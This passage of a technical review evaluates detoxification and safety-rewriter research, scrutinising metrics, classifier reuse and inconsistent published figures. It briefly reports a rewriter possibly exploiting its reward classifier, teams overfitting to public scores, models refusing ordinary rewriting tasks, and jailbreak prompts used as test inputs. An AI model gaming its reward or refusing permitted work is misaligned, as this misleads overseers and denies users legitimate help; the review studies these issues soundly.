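| SomethingAwful | Prompted Llama 3 70B | 0.522 | 0.864 |
| Word deletion | Removes listed words | 0.447 | 0.470 |
| Team cake | Prompted Kimi | 0.408 | 0.907 |

People rated team cake's English rewrites the best, but those rewrites scored below simple word deletion on the automatic measure. Much of the reason seems to be ChrF, which rewards a rewrite for using the same words as one particular person's rewrite. People gave a perfect fluency score of 1.00 to the English system with the lowest ChrF, 0.311. They gave the lowest fluency score, 0.88, to word deletion, which had a ChrF of 0.691.

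The safety classifier also failed in Chinese. It gave the human-written references an average safety score of 0.27, while crowdworkers gave them 0.96. This lowered the references' joint score to 0.20 in the automatic evaluation, compared with 0.93 in the human evaluation.

Human scores also need careful interpretation. A judgement that neither text was more toxic counted as 0.5 for safety, so a system that returned every sentence unchanged should have scored about 0.5 overall (0.5 × 1 × 1), which is higher than word deletion scored in English.

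In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) tested the automatic measures against the crowdworkers' judgements. ChrF had almost no correlation with human fluency judgements in Arabic, German, Chinese, English and Ukrainian. XCOMET, a translation measure that takes the original, the rewrite and a reference as input, did better, but its correlation ranged from moderate in Amharic and Russian to weak in German and Hindi. They also proposed judging toxicity relative to the original and the human reference, to depend less on one classifier's calibration.

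### TextDetox in 2025

Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* that the next round adopted these ideas. A rewrite got 0 for safety if the classifier rated it more toxic than the original, and 1 if it was less toxic than the reference. The similarity score became a weighted average of similarity to the original and to the reference, and a smaller version of XCOMET replaced ChrF.

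Returning every input unchanged scored much higher under the new scoring, averaging 0.475 in 2025 compared with 0.126 in 2024 for the same nine languages. The best team in 2025 scored 0.685, so a system with a respectable joint score may be little better than one that copies its input. Because the scoring changed, scores from the two years can't be compared.

Crude methods could also score well. In *Team The Toxinators 2000 at TextDetox CLEF 2025/Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, Totok, Ermolaev and colleagues (2025) tried deleting whole toxic words and deleting only the toxic part of a word, which can leave a stray "er" behind. In Ukrainian, deleting only the toxic part scored 0.694, compared with 0.581 for deleting the whole word.

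The 2025 organisers used a language model as a second judge in place of crowdworkers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 12,279 pairs with human ratings from earlier competitions. In most languages, its ratings of toxicity and content matched human ratings better than those of the other models they tested, including GPT-4.1 mini. For fluency, none of the general models reached a correlation of 0.35 with human ratings. Fine-tuning did not help, because 92% of the training pairs had the top fluency rating and the models learned to give that rating every time. The organisers kept XCOMET for fluency.

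Some conclusions depended on the scoring method. On the automatic score, a fine-tuned mT0 model beat OpenAI's o3-mini in English by 0.727 to 0.688, and the organisers concluded from results like this that prompting alone is not enough. With the fine-tuned judge, o3-mini came out ahead in English, by 0.893 to 0.843. Most of the change came from the content score, which for o3-mini was 0.768 using embedding similarity and 0.995 using the judge. Averaged over the nine languages, mT0 scored higher than o3-mini with both methods.

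The judge gave the human-written Hebrew references only 0.58 for content, less than it gave nearly all the systems. The organisers count Hebrew among the languages where systems surpassed people, but the references may have scored low because they are loose paraphrases or because the judge is poor at Hebrew.

These tests also leave out many of the hardest cases. Dementieva and colleagues found that only 1,103 of 3,521 toxic German sentences could be made civil without losing their meaning. The annotator of the 2025 Japanese data considered 3,488 sentences and rewrote 600, rejecting most of the others because the whole text was toxic. A high TextDetox score therefore applies to toxic sentences that also have some civil content.

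### Using one classifier for several jobs

Developers often use the same classifier to filter the training pairs, decide which drafts to rewrite and score the results. The scores then don't reveal the classifier's mistakes. Suppose it misses 30 of 100 harmful drafts. Those 30 go through unchanged, and the rewriter repairs the other 70. The classifier then scores all 100 outputs as safe, although 30 are still harmful.

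Njeh and colleagues used LangKit scores both to trigger their BART rewriter and to measure the improvement. *Lexicon-Guided Detoxification and Classifier-Gated Rewriting* (Lai-Lopez, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detoxification system for TextDetox that is gated by a classifier. This design is sensible, but a similar classifier can't then provide independent evidence that the system works.

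Choosing among several rewrites by score also makes the chosen one look safer than it is. If a classifier's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a developer picks the highest-scoring of five equally safe rewrites, that rewrite will appear about 0.12 safer than average by luck alone.

Several 2024 TextDetox teams used the organisers' own measures to train their systems or choose outputs. One team used the toxicity classifier as a reward in reinforcement learning, and another used it to filter training data. SmurfCat generated several rewrites and picked the best by safety and similarity scores. In German, its automatic safety score was 0.921, compared with 0.799 for SomethingAwful, but people rated SomethingAwful higher, at 0.898 to SmurfCat's 0.856. The order also reversed in Spanish, but not in English. Dementieva and colleagues warn in their 2024 overview that some teams may have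 overfitted to the public automatic scores.

A language model judge can have a similar bias. GPT-4 wrote many of the corrections in Aligner's training data, so when GPT-4 judges Aligner's answers, it may rate them higher partly because they resemble its own. Judges may also rate longer answers higher regardless of quality.

A developer can reduce these risks by scoring the results with a classifier trained on different data and having people check a random sample. The sample should include drafts the gate approved, because any harm it missed will be in those drafts.

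## How well do small encoder-decoder rewriters work?

Small encoder-decoder models such as BART are good at removing rude wording, but there is little evidence that they can fix dangerous advice. Most of their good results come from tests on toxic sentences that people posted online. The two main tests on chatbot replies are the SafeConv experiments, which are informative but used weak chatbots, and those in the 2025 paper by Njeh and colleagues, which has serious problems.

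### SafeConv's rewriter on four chatbots

Zhang and colleagues trained BART-base to turn a prompt and an unsafe reply into a safe reply. On SafeConv's test set, the model got a BLEU score of 63.0 and a perplexity of 1.61, but neither number is very informative. Some of the annotators' safe replies repeat much of the unsafe reply, so a model can raise its BLEU score by copying, and the paper doesn't report a score for copying the unsafe reply unchanged. The paper also doesn't specify which model computed the perplexity. A value this low is probably the rewriter's own perplexity on the annotators' replies, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.62 (1/1.61). The perplexity would then measure how well the rewriter learned the data rather than how fluent its output is.

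The test on chatbots is more useful. Zhang and colleagues collected 14,632 prompts from Chinese social media, choosing ones where a toxicity classifier had flagged the original human reply. Four open chatbots answered them, and SafeConv's safety classifier flagged about 3% of the answers. The rewriter rewrote those, and the same classifier checked the results. The counts are averages over four runs:

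| Chatbot | Parameters | Flagged drafts | Still unsafe, rewriter sees reply only | Still unsafe, rewriter sees prompt too | Still unsafe after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDialGPT-base | 95.5 million | 484.0 | 224.5 | 174.5 | 85.0 |
| CDialGPT-large | 95.5 million | 439.8 | 213.5 | 176.0 | 89.0 |
| EVA-base | 300 million | 445.0 | 235.0 | 156.3 | 75.5 |
| EVA-large | 970 million | 502.8 | 255.5 | 160.5 | 71.5 |

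According to the classifier, the standard rewriter fixed 60–68% of the flagged replies. The version that wasn't given the prompt fixed 47–54%, so the prompt helps a good deal. In most of the failures, the rewriter either copied the unsafe reply or removed only part of the problem.

For the last column, Zhang and colleagues trained the original rewriter with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. The reward was the classifier's probability that the rewrite was safe, minus 0.5, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original rewriter. Training needed only 1,284 examples where the original rewriter had failed and took about 20 minutes on one GPU. The success rate rose to 80–86%.

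The classifier supplied both the reward and the final count, so the rewriter could have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes, for example with safe but meaningless replies. Human ratings suggest that it mostly didn't. Five annotators rated 100 cases on a scale from 1 to 5. Average fluency was 3.27 for the drafts, 3.25 for the first rewriter and 3.38 after reinforcement learning. Coherence with the conversation rose from 2.27 to 2.29 and then 2.39. Informativeness was slightly lower after rewriting, at 2.75 and then 2.79 compared with 2.85 for the drafts, because the rewriter sometimes just deletes the unsafe part.

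The annotators' safety labels are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't make clear which cases they come from. Annotators judged 92.6% of the drafts unsafe, 36.5% of the first rewrites and 9.7% of the rewrites after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and the classifier roughly agree. The drop from 92.6% to 36.5% is a relative reduction of 61%, close to the classifier's figures (the 56.1% in the paper is the difference in percentage points). However, they describe the 100 cases as ones that the rewriter had successfully converted from unsafe to safe. If the safety labels come from those cases, people found more than a third of the rewrites that the classifier had labelled safe to be unsafe, and the first rewriter's true success rate was nearer 40% than 64%. If they come from a random sample of flagged drafts, they broadly support the classifier's figures.

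A bigger limitation is that all four chatbots are small. Each has under a billion parameters, and BART-base is larger than two of them. Their drafts were poor even apart from safety, scoring 2.27 out of 5 for coherence, so a rewrite could fairly easily do no worse. Zhang and colleagues left tests on stronger chatbots to future work.

### Would a canned reply do better?

Zhang and colleagues argue that rewriting is better than a canned response, but they don't test the two against each other. They rely on the donut example and on the reasonable point that a reply written for the conversation will fit it better.

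Canned replies would be safer than rewrites, because a developer can read every canned reply in advance, whereas the rewriter left 14–20% of flagged replies unsafe even after reinforcement learning. The case for rewriting therefore depends on how much users prefer the result. The rewrites scored about 2.4 out of 5 for coherence, so users might not prefer them to a well-written change of subject, though a rewriter given better drafts might do much better.

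A developer can also check each rewrite and send a canned reply if the classifier still flags it. At SafeConv's rates, about 83% of flagged drafts would get a rewrite and 17% a canned reply. Hu and colleagues similarly blocked any rewrite that failed a second check.

### BART on answers from GPT-4 and three other models

Njeh and colleagues tested their BART rewriter on much stronger upstream models: GPT-4, PaLM2, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2b-it. The prompts came from three public collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's instructions). The paper doesn't give the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

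For comparison, they tested an altered version of ProFS, a method that removes toxic directions from a model's internal representations. The table shows average scores. The attack score is LangKit's jail-breaking score, which measures similarity to known attack prompts.

| Upstream model | Toxicity: draft | After BART | After altered ProFS | Attack score: draft | After BART | After altered ProFS |
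|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| PaLM2 | 0.43 | 0.31 | Not tested | 0.22 | 0.21 | Not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2b-it | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

BART lowered average toxicity by 15% for GPT-4, 28% for PaLM2, 26% for Mistral and 11% for Gemma, and average attack scores by 22%, 5%, 23% and 19%, respectively. These percentages agree with the paper's abstract to within a point, but its introduction gives different figures for two of the models. It reports reductions of 10% and 12.5% for GPT-4 instead of 15% and 22%, and 6.5% instead of 19% for Gemma's attack score.

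The reductions are hard to interpret because BART had little to improve on this measure. Before any correction, the average attack scores were between 0.22 and 0.32, about the same as the score for WhyLabs' harmless request for a joke.

The toxicity scores are also strange, and may not come from a toxicity classifier. Toxic-comment classifiers usually give polite text a score near 0, but GPT-4's least toxic draft scored 0.24. When Njeh and colleagues describe their toxicity test, they name only one part of LangKit, the module that measures similarity to attacks.

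Even if both scores measure the right things, they could have dropped because the answers became less informative. HH-RLHF contains many failed answers, and a BART model that had learned from them to reply "I don't understand the question" would probably lower both scores. Njeh and colleagues print a few example rewrites but report no human ratings. They write that BART maintains coherence and fluency, but they don't measure either. They also write that it is faster than ProFS, but they give no timings.

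### Numbers that don't fit together

Besides choosing the thresholds on the test data, Njeh and colleagues report results that are inconsistent with each other. If the gate sends only some drafts to BART and leaves the rest alone, then

fall in the average = share of drafts rewritten × average fall among those drafts.

For Mistral, the reported average toxicity reduction among drafts above the 0.50 threshold is 0.04. The overall average reportedly fell by 0.11, but it could have fallen by only 0.04 even if every draft had been above the threshold. The attack gate can't explain the difference, because no Mistral draft reached its threshold. The 0.04 figure also can't be right because no corrected answer scored above 0.39, so every draft that started above 0.50 must have fallen by at least 0.11.

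The GPT-4 figures take slightly more work to check, because the paper doesn't give the share of drafts above the threshold. Cantelli's inequality limits how much of any distribution can lie far above its average. For an average μ and standard deviation σ, the share of scores at or above μ + k is at most

σ² / (σ² + k²).

GPT-4's drafts have an average toxicity of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the toxicity gate's threshold is 0.58, which is 0.18 above the average. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 0.12² / (0.12² + 0.18²), or 31%, of the drafts could have triggered the gate. The reported average reduction among those drafts is 0.13, so the overall average could fall by at most 0.04, but the reported fall is 0.06. Rounding in the published figures is too small to explain the difference.

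The attack gate might account for the rest, but by the same inequality it flagged at most 11% of GPT-4's drafts. The flagged drafts' toxicity would have to fall by about 0.18 on average, more than it fell in the drafts that BART rewrote because they were toxic. It seems more likely that BART also rewrote drafts below the threshold, as Mistral's scores suggested, or that the threshold results and the main results come from different data.

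### The ProFS comparison

The original ProFS edits the upstream model itself. Njeh and colleagues used all four models through APIs, which give no access to a model's internals, so they built a substitute. They obtained embeddings from an outside service, found the directions in which toxic and non-toxic samples differed most, and removed those directions from the embeddings of the answers. They don't explain how an edited embedding becomes a readable answer.

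They conclude that ProFS does slightly worse than BART. That is true of the attack scores, where BART is better by 0.04 for all three models. On toxicity, BART is better by only 0.01 for GPT-4 and Mistral, while ProFS is better by 0.06 for Gemma, so ProFS has the lower average toxicity (0.34 compared with BART's 0.35).

None of this shows how BART compares with the real ProFS. A proper comparison was possible for two of the four models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2b-it, because their weights can be downloaded. Njeh and colleagues are right that a text rewriter has the advantage of working through an API, but that advantage doesn't depend on the scores.

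### The MRPC test of meaning

To test whether BART preserves meaning, Njeh and colleagues used MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs from news articles, labeled for whether the two sentences mean the same thing. They ran each sentence through BART separately, then used a classifier based on the language model DeBERTa to predict whether the rewritten sentences in each pair were equivalent. Its accuracy was 0.568 on the original pairs and 0.561 on the rewritten ones, and they took the small difference as evidence that BART had preserved the meaning.

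The classifier's accuracy on untouched sentences is 0.568, which is worse than the score of about 0.67 it would get by always answering "equivalent", the label on roughly two thirds of MRPC's pairs. A classifier this weak is unlikely to detect whether BART damages the sentences.

A more basic flaw in the design is that the test never compares a rewrite with its original, so a rewriter that destroyed all meaning could look like an improvement. If BART replaced every sentence with "I don't understand the question", the two sentences in each pair would be identical, the classifier would presumably call every pair equivalent, and accuracy would rise to about 0.67.

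The sentences are also ordinary news text with nothing toxic to remove. At best, the test could show whether BART leaves acceptable text alone, but that too would require comparing each sentence with its own rewrite.

### Rude sentences

The evidence is much better for single toxic sentences. Yu and colleagues trained BART, T5 and two larger decoder-only models on ParaDetox, then tested them on ParaDetox and on samples from two other datasets. The scores are joint scores out of 100:

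| Model | ParaDetox | DetoxLLM dataset | Hugging Face dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 46.9 | 27.3 | 55.1 |
| BART | 66.4 | 39.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | 66.9 | 40.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 65.4 | 44.5 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with reinforcement learning | 68.3 | 51.9 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reinforcement learning | 69.6 | 51.3 | 72.7 |

With ordinary supervised training, BART does about as well as Qwen on all three datasets and falls behind Llama only on the two unfamiliar ones. It also beats both larger models when they get five examples in the prompt. In that setting, Qwen scored 63.9 on ParaDetox. Llama scored 37.5, largely because it refused to rewrite 213 of the 671 sentences.

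The larger models clearly outperform BART only when trained with reinforcement learning, which Yu and colleagues did not try on BART. SafeConv's rewriter, which is a BART model, improved a lot with reinforcement learning, so part of the gap may be due to the training method rather than model size.

T5's low score may also be partly due to how it was trained. T5 left more than a third of the ParaDetox sentences toxic or unanswered, but YOPO, an earlier system that adapts T5 by prompt tuning (training a short prompt instead of the whole model), scored 62.6 on the same test.

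All the supervised models do worse on unfamiliar text. A classifier classified 87% of BART's rewrites as non-toxic on ParaDetox but only 60% on the DetoxLLM dataset, which contains web addresses, usernames and emojis. Llama's figure fell from 86% to 64%. A rewriter of any size is therefore likely to do worse on real traffic than on the test portion of its own dataset.

Training pairs can matter as much as the model. In *LLM in the Loop*, training BART-large on GPT-4o-mini's civil versions instead of crowdworkers' lowered its content preservation score from 0.85 to 0.70 but raised its fluency score from 0.71 to 0.91. In a side-by-side comparison in *SynthDetoxM*, a model trained on synthetic pairs won 59% of the time, while the same model trained on human-written pairs won 19%.

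Judging by the scores in *LLM in the Loop*, hate speech seems nearly as easy to rewrite as swearing. BART-large trained on ParaDeHate made 95% of test posts non-toxic according to a classifier, and its rewrites scored 0.78 for content and 0.71 for fluency. Of the GPT-4o-mini rewrites it learned from, 98% were non-toxic, and they scored 0.74 for content and 0.76 for fluency. Without this training, only 32% of BART's outputs were non-toxic.

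This result is less impressive because about 30% of the posts, probably among the worst, are missing from both the training and test data. GPT-4o-mini refused to rewrite 4,103 of the 11,905 posts, and a second prompt recovered only 474 of those. The classifier may also give better scores to posts that no longer contain slurs but remain hateful.

### Against the largest models

Very large models probably write better English rewrites than BART does. One baseline in the 2025 TextDetox competition translates text into English, rewrites it with BART-base and translates it back. English text needs no translation, so the English score is effectively BART's own. Dementieva and colleagues report that BART scored 0.684 on the automatic measure, close to GPT-4's 0.708. The gap was wider with their fine-tuned judge model, which gave BART 0.743, GPT-4 0.858 and o3-mini a higher score still. The judge's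 scores are probably more accurate, since the automatic measure badly underrated English rewrites that people liked in the 2024 competition.

BART is small and takes little compute to run, but this is only an advantage in languages it was trained on. Averaged over the nine languages with training data, the translation baseline scored 0.481 on the automatic measure, compared with 0.475 for returning the toxic text unchanged. On the six new languages, it scored 0.342, compared with 0.482 for unchanged text. A developer working in a language BART wasn't trained on needs a multilingual model.

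The usual choice is mT0-XL, an encoder-decoder model that is not small, with over 3 billion parameters. Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026) adapted it to Tatar, a Turkic language with little training data, in *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*. They trained it on about 31,000 Russian pairs that another model had translated into Tatar. For each sentence, the system generates 180 rewrites and keeps the one with the best combined score for neutrality and similarity. Its joint score on the TextDetox data was 0.695, compared with 0.636 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.562 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.539 for GPT-5 Chat. On a second set of 701 sentences, its lead over Claude was smaller, at 0.680 to 0.660.

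This comparison favours the specialised system, Tatoxa, because it selects its rewrites using the same kinds of toxicity and similarity models that later score them. Alimova and colleagues don't report how well it does without this step. The scoring also seems to reward very small edits, because deleting words on a list scored 0.579 on the TextDetox data, above both Claude and GPT-5. There are no human ratings, so it is unclear whether Tatar speakers would prefer Tatoxa's rewrites.

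### Harmful advice and long answers

Small models are well suited to fixing rude wording because the problem usually lies in a few words and the model can copy the rest. BART can delete "you moron" from a reply about a lost file without any information about computers. Dangerous advice is harder to fix. If a reply recommends an overdose of paracetamol, the model has to supply a safe dose or detect that it should send the user elsewhere. A model with 140 million parameters stores far less of the knowledge this requires than the chatbot it is correcting.

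None of these experiments measures how often a small rewriter succeeds at this. SafeConv contains harmful suggestions as well as insults, but Zhang and colleagues report only one overall success rate. They also chose their test prompts with a classifier trained on toxic comments, which probably favoured conversations that attract insults. Njeh and colleagues used prompts that are more likely to produce dangerous answers, but they didn't check whether the answers were dangerous before or after rewriting.

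There is also very little evidence on long answers. SafeConv's replies are short, and most detoxification datasets consist of single sentences or short posts. Njeh and colleagues trained BART on HH-RLHF answers of around 70 tokens and then applied it to answers from models such as GPT-4, which often write several hundred. The paper doesn't report the length of the drafts or the rewrites, so BART may have made some answers safer mainly by deleting most of their text. The standard BART model can also read only 1,024 tokens. A long jailbreak prompt could use up much of that limit, and the developer would have to shorten either the prompt or the draft.

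## How well do larger rewriters trained on written corrections work?

Larger rewriters clearly improve weak chatbots, but whether they improve strong ones is much less certain. Most of the evidence comes from Aligner, which Ji and colleagues tested mainly on models from 2023. In two later tests by IBM researchers, ordinary chat models given written instructions corrected drafts about as well as trained rewriters.

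### Aligner on 11 upstream models

Ji and colleagues trained Aligner at three sizes (2, 7 and 13 billion parameters) and used each version to correct answers from 11 upstream models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and eight open models, some of which already had safety training.

BeaverTails and HarmfulQA each supplied 700 questions, most of them harmful. Judges compared the draft with the rewrite, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Three other datasets tested empathy towards people describing emotional situations, reasoning about dialogues, and honesty on questions that invite common misconceptions. These are the net win rates for the 7-billion-parameter rewriter, in percent:

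| Test | Alpaca-7B | Llama2-70B-Chat | GPT-4 | Average of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | +99.4 | +95.0 | +27.7 | +82.5 |
| Reasoning | +78.7 | +70.1 | +6.2 | +55.2 |
| BeaverTails: helpful | +34.9 | +5.2 | +18.6 | +27.6 |
| BeaverTails: harmless | +47.0 | +2.4 | +25.8 | +21.2 |
| HarmfulQA: helpful | +38.2 | −6.6 | +16.3 | +16.1 |
| HarmfulQA: harmless | +70.7 | +4.1 | +28.0 | +26.4 |
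| Honesty | +11.8 | +9.1 | −1.2 | +4.0 |

Alpaca-7B is a weak model without safety training, so Aligner had a lot to correct. When asked how to hurt somebody without getting arrested, Alpaca listed several ways to hit them, and Aligner replaced the list with advice to talk to the person.

Llama2-70B-Chat already had extensive safety training, and its gains in harmlessness were small. They could be due to chance, because with 700 questions the margin of error on a net win rate can be as large as 7 percentage points. Helpfulness on HarmfulQA fell for Llama2-70B-Chat, for Llama2-7B-Chat and, by 1.0%, for Vicuna-33B. These drops are also within the margin of error, but Aligner shortened Llama 2's answers, which may have removed useful information.

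Ji and colleagues report two average gains in helpfulness. The 21.9% gain on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA is more relevant to a safety rewriter than the 68.9% gain, which is the average of the empathy and reasoning tests. The average harmlessness gain on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA was 23.8%. The empathy scores may also overstate Aligner's performance, because Ji and colleagues set aside 4,300 prompts from the same dataset for training.

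Larger rewriters improved harmlessness only slightly more than smaller ones, with average gains of about 22%, 24% and 26% for the three sizes. On GPT-4's answers, the harmlessness gain fell from 29% with the smallest rewriter to 23% with the largest, while the helpfulness gain rose from 10% to 30%. Perhaps the larger rewriter added more information, some of which could be judged harmful.

### Why GPT-4 seems to gain so much

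Surprisingly, GPT-4 gained far more in harmlessness than Llama2-70B-Chat did, partly because GPT-4 often refused in a single sentence. When a user asked for brothels in Tokyo, for example, GPT-4 wrote only "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." The largest Aligner also declined, but added warnings and suggested going to local events to meet people. Neither answer is dangerous, but the rewrite can still win the comparison. Claude 2, whose drafts were even shorter on average, gained 36% in harmlessness and 64% in helpfulness.

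GPT-4, the judge, had instructions to avoid ties wherever possible, which made such wins more likely. If both answers are safe, it may pick a winner on tone alone, so the 27% gain for GPT-4 doesn't mean that Aligner removed much harm.

As the judge, GPT-4 might also have favoured rewrites that resembled its own corrections in Aligner's training data, but a double-blind human evaluation suggests that any such bias was small. When the smallest Aligner corrected GPT-4's answers, the harmlessness gain was 25.4% according to people and 29.2% according to the GPT-4 judge. For Alpaca's answers, the gains were 62.2% and 65.3%. The human and GPT-4 results differed by no more than 4 points for any of the four upstream models evaluated.

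### Asking the upstream model to revise itself

A developer can ask the upstream model to revise its own answer instead of adding a rewriter. Ji and colleagues tried this with revision prompts from *Constitutional AI* and with a method called self-critique, in which the model first points out weaknesses in its answer. The table gives the gain in helpfulness, then the gain in harmlessness:

| Upstream model | Revision prompts | Self-critique | Aligner-7B |
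|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +20.0 / +9.7 | +26.6 / +15.3 | +17.5 / +26.9 |
| Alpaca2-7B | +20.0 / +24.1 | +30.1 / +14.4 | +36.6 / +58.9 |
| Beaver-7B | +5.0 / +7.7 | +12.8 / −11.6 | +15.4 / +9.0 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | −0.5 / +27.4 | +15.0 / +11.1 | +17.8 / +19.5 |

Aligner came first on six of the eight measures. It scored below both other methods on GPT-4's helpfulness, and below the revision prompts on Llama2-13B-Chat's harmlessness. GPT-4 was good at improving its own answers, and today's models are probably better at it. Self-revision still takes more compute per answer when the upstream model is large, because that model has to run again.

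### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, the upstream model writes N answers and one is picked using a score. Aligner beat this method on every dataset for all eight open upstream models, both with N set to 5 and with N set to 10. For Llama2-70B-Chat, however, Aligner's lead on the two safety datasets was only 1 to 6 points.

Strangely, Aligner's average lead was larger against the best of ten answers than against the best of five, on all seven measures. With a good scorer, the best of ten should be harder to beat. Ji and colleagues don't describe the scorer, and it may have been a poor one. They also didn't run this comparison on GPT-4 or the other commercial models.

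### Aligner compared with fine-tuning

Ji and colleagues also compared Alpaca-7B plus Aligner with versions of Alpaca-7B trained directly. On the correction dataset, Aligner beat supervised fine-tuning by 23.1% on helpfulness, RLHF by 24.4% and DPO by 49.1%. On harmlessness, it beat RLHF by 21.9% but only tied with supervised fine-tuning (+0.4%) and DPO (+0.1%). On three preference datasets, it beat RLHF and DPO on both measures, by 3 to 33 points. One of the three was HH-RLHF, so the rewriter could learn enough even from pairs of separate answers to improve a weak model.

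The comparison with fine-tuning used the same amount of data for each method, but it was unequal in other ways:

- The learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was a twentieth of Aligner's, so that baseline may have learned too little.
- Aligner started from Llama 2 or Gemma, which are newer than the original LLaMA model behind Alpaca-7B.
- Aligner needs a second model at run time, so each answer takes more computation.

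The evaluation doesn't compare Aligner with its own base model fine-tuned to answer the questions directly. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from editing Alpaca's draft and how much from bringing in a better model.

Ji and colleagues ran one comparison with nearly equal model sizes, in which Llama2-7B-Chat with a 7-billion-parameter Aligner did better than Llama2-13B-Chat. Llama2-13B-Chat with the largest Aligner, 26 billion parameters in total, fell slightly short of Llama2-70B-Chat. The smaller pair is still a reasonable choice for a developer who can't run a 70-billion-parameter model.

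In *MetaAligner*, a different research group (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained its own copy of Aligner and compared it with other ways of improving Llama2-7B-Chat, with training compute more closely matched. Aligner took 237 GPU hours and a form of supervised fine-tuning took 247, while multi-objective versions of DPO and RLHF took 406 and 1,892. Against reference answers from HH-RLHF, Aligner won 74.7% of comparisons, supervised fine-tuning 72.7%, the DPO version 69.0% and the RLHF version 63.8%. Aligner's lead over supervised fine-tuning was larger on UltraFeedback, at 43.2% to 31.5%. These results support the view that Aligner is efficient to train, but the GPU hours don't include the compute needed to run it on every answer.

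### Stream Aligner's results

Lou and colleagues report larger gains for Stream Aligner, which corrects an answer one sentence at a time. With a 2-billion-parameter rewriter, they say, Llama2-70B-Chat gained 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness. Both figures are from round 7, where each round consists of a new sentence from the upstream model and its correction. Other rounds look quite different:

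| Round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +70.9 | +76.1 | +73.4 | +51.0 | +41.2 | +27.9 | +9.9 |
| Harmlessness | −32.7 | +9.7 | −23.1 | −12.0 | +36.0 | +20.0 | +22.2 |

Helpfulness peaked at round 3 and then fell, which Lou and colleagues put down to answers becoming too wordy. Harmlessness was worse than the upstream model's in six of the seven rounds before round 7. It also varied widely between rounds, which they attribute to an unstable evaluation method. Round 7 had the best harmlessness score, so the later rounds are a safer guide to what a developer could expect. In those rounds, helpfulness rose by 10–28% and harmlessness by 20–25%.

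Lou and colleagues also tried a version in which the small rewriter finishes the answer itself after a set number of rounds. With two rounds, it gained 49.6% in helpfulness and 45.5% in harmlessness, both higher than the headline result. They prefer the main version because it needs less computation. But these gains are hard to reconcile with their argument that Stream Aligner works by drawing out what the larger model knows. If a 2-billion-parameter model can write much of the answer and still beat Llama2-70B-Chat, the judge may be giving higher scores for a style that the rewriter learned in training.

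The mathematics results are more convincing because each answer can be marked right or wrong. An 8-billion-parameter rewriter raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5 percentage points on 700 problems, or about 25 problems. A 70-billion-parameter rewriter raised it by only slightly more, 3.6 points after 15 rounds. The problems came from the three easiest levels of a standard test, and the training corrections came from much larger models, including GPT-4. Still, this is fairly good evidence that a small rewriter can fix some of a larger model's mistakes.

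### Tests at IBM

Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Aligner on three newer upstream models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B. All three were base versions with no safety training, so there was again a lot to correct.

A panel of three language models preferred Aligner's version to the draft 95% of the time on BeaverTails and 91% on HarmfulQA. These are plain win rates, so they aren't comparable with the net win rates above. The chat version of Llama 3 8B, given only a written instruction to correct the draft, won 98% of the time on both datasets. When a second panel of three reward models judged the same comparisons, Aligner won 93% of the time on BeaverTails and 90% on HarmfulQA, and the prompted Llama won 94% and 92%.

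The judges often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28 for the language models and 0.43 for the reward models. Differences of two or three points therefore mean little, but the prompted model was clearly no worse. Another trained rewriter, also with 7 billion parameters, won only 63% of comparisons on BeaverTails and 33% on TruthfulQA, so training doesn't guarantee a good rewriter.

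Azmat and colleagues also measured when Aligner chose to correct. They gave it responses already labelled safe or harmful and counted a response as rewritten if the BLEU score between input and output was 0.5 or lower. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply these rates:

| Dataset | Harmful responses left mostly unchanged | Safe responses rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 15% | 31% |
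| SafeRLHF | 13% | 59% |
| XSTest | 10% | 22% |

XSTest contains many harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The figures are only a rough guide to Aligner's mistakes, because a small edit can make an answer safe and Aligner may rewrite a safe answer to make it more helpful. Even so, Aligner rewrote far more safe answers than one would expect from a model that had learned to copy them.

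The same researchers sent harmful requests to the upstream models, some of them disguised to get past safety training. Aligner made the answers less harmful on average for all three models, with or without the disguise. IBM's own smaller rewriter did much worse on the disguised requests, and with one upstream model it didn't help. It corrects a draft only if it first labels the draft harmful, and a disguise can hide the harm. The attacks were standard ones, so the results don't cover an attacker who knows about the rewriter and writes a prompt to fool both it and the upstream model.

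### Newer rewriters

Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, give each kind of harm its own corrector. They trained six, for profanity, social bias, violence and so on, along with a router that reads the draft and picks one. All of them are adapters, small additions to the weights of the upstream model:

W = W₀ + AB,

where W₀ is an original weight matrix, which stays fixed, and A and B are much smaller matrices that the developer trains. The adapters switch on only after a special marker in the text. Everything before the marker is processed exactly as the upstream model processed it, so the system can reuse that computation. The wait for the first corrected token therefore doesn't grow with the length of the conversation, as it does with ordinary adapters.

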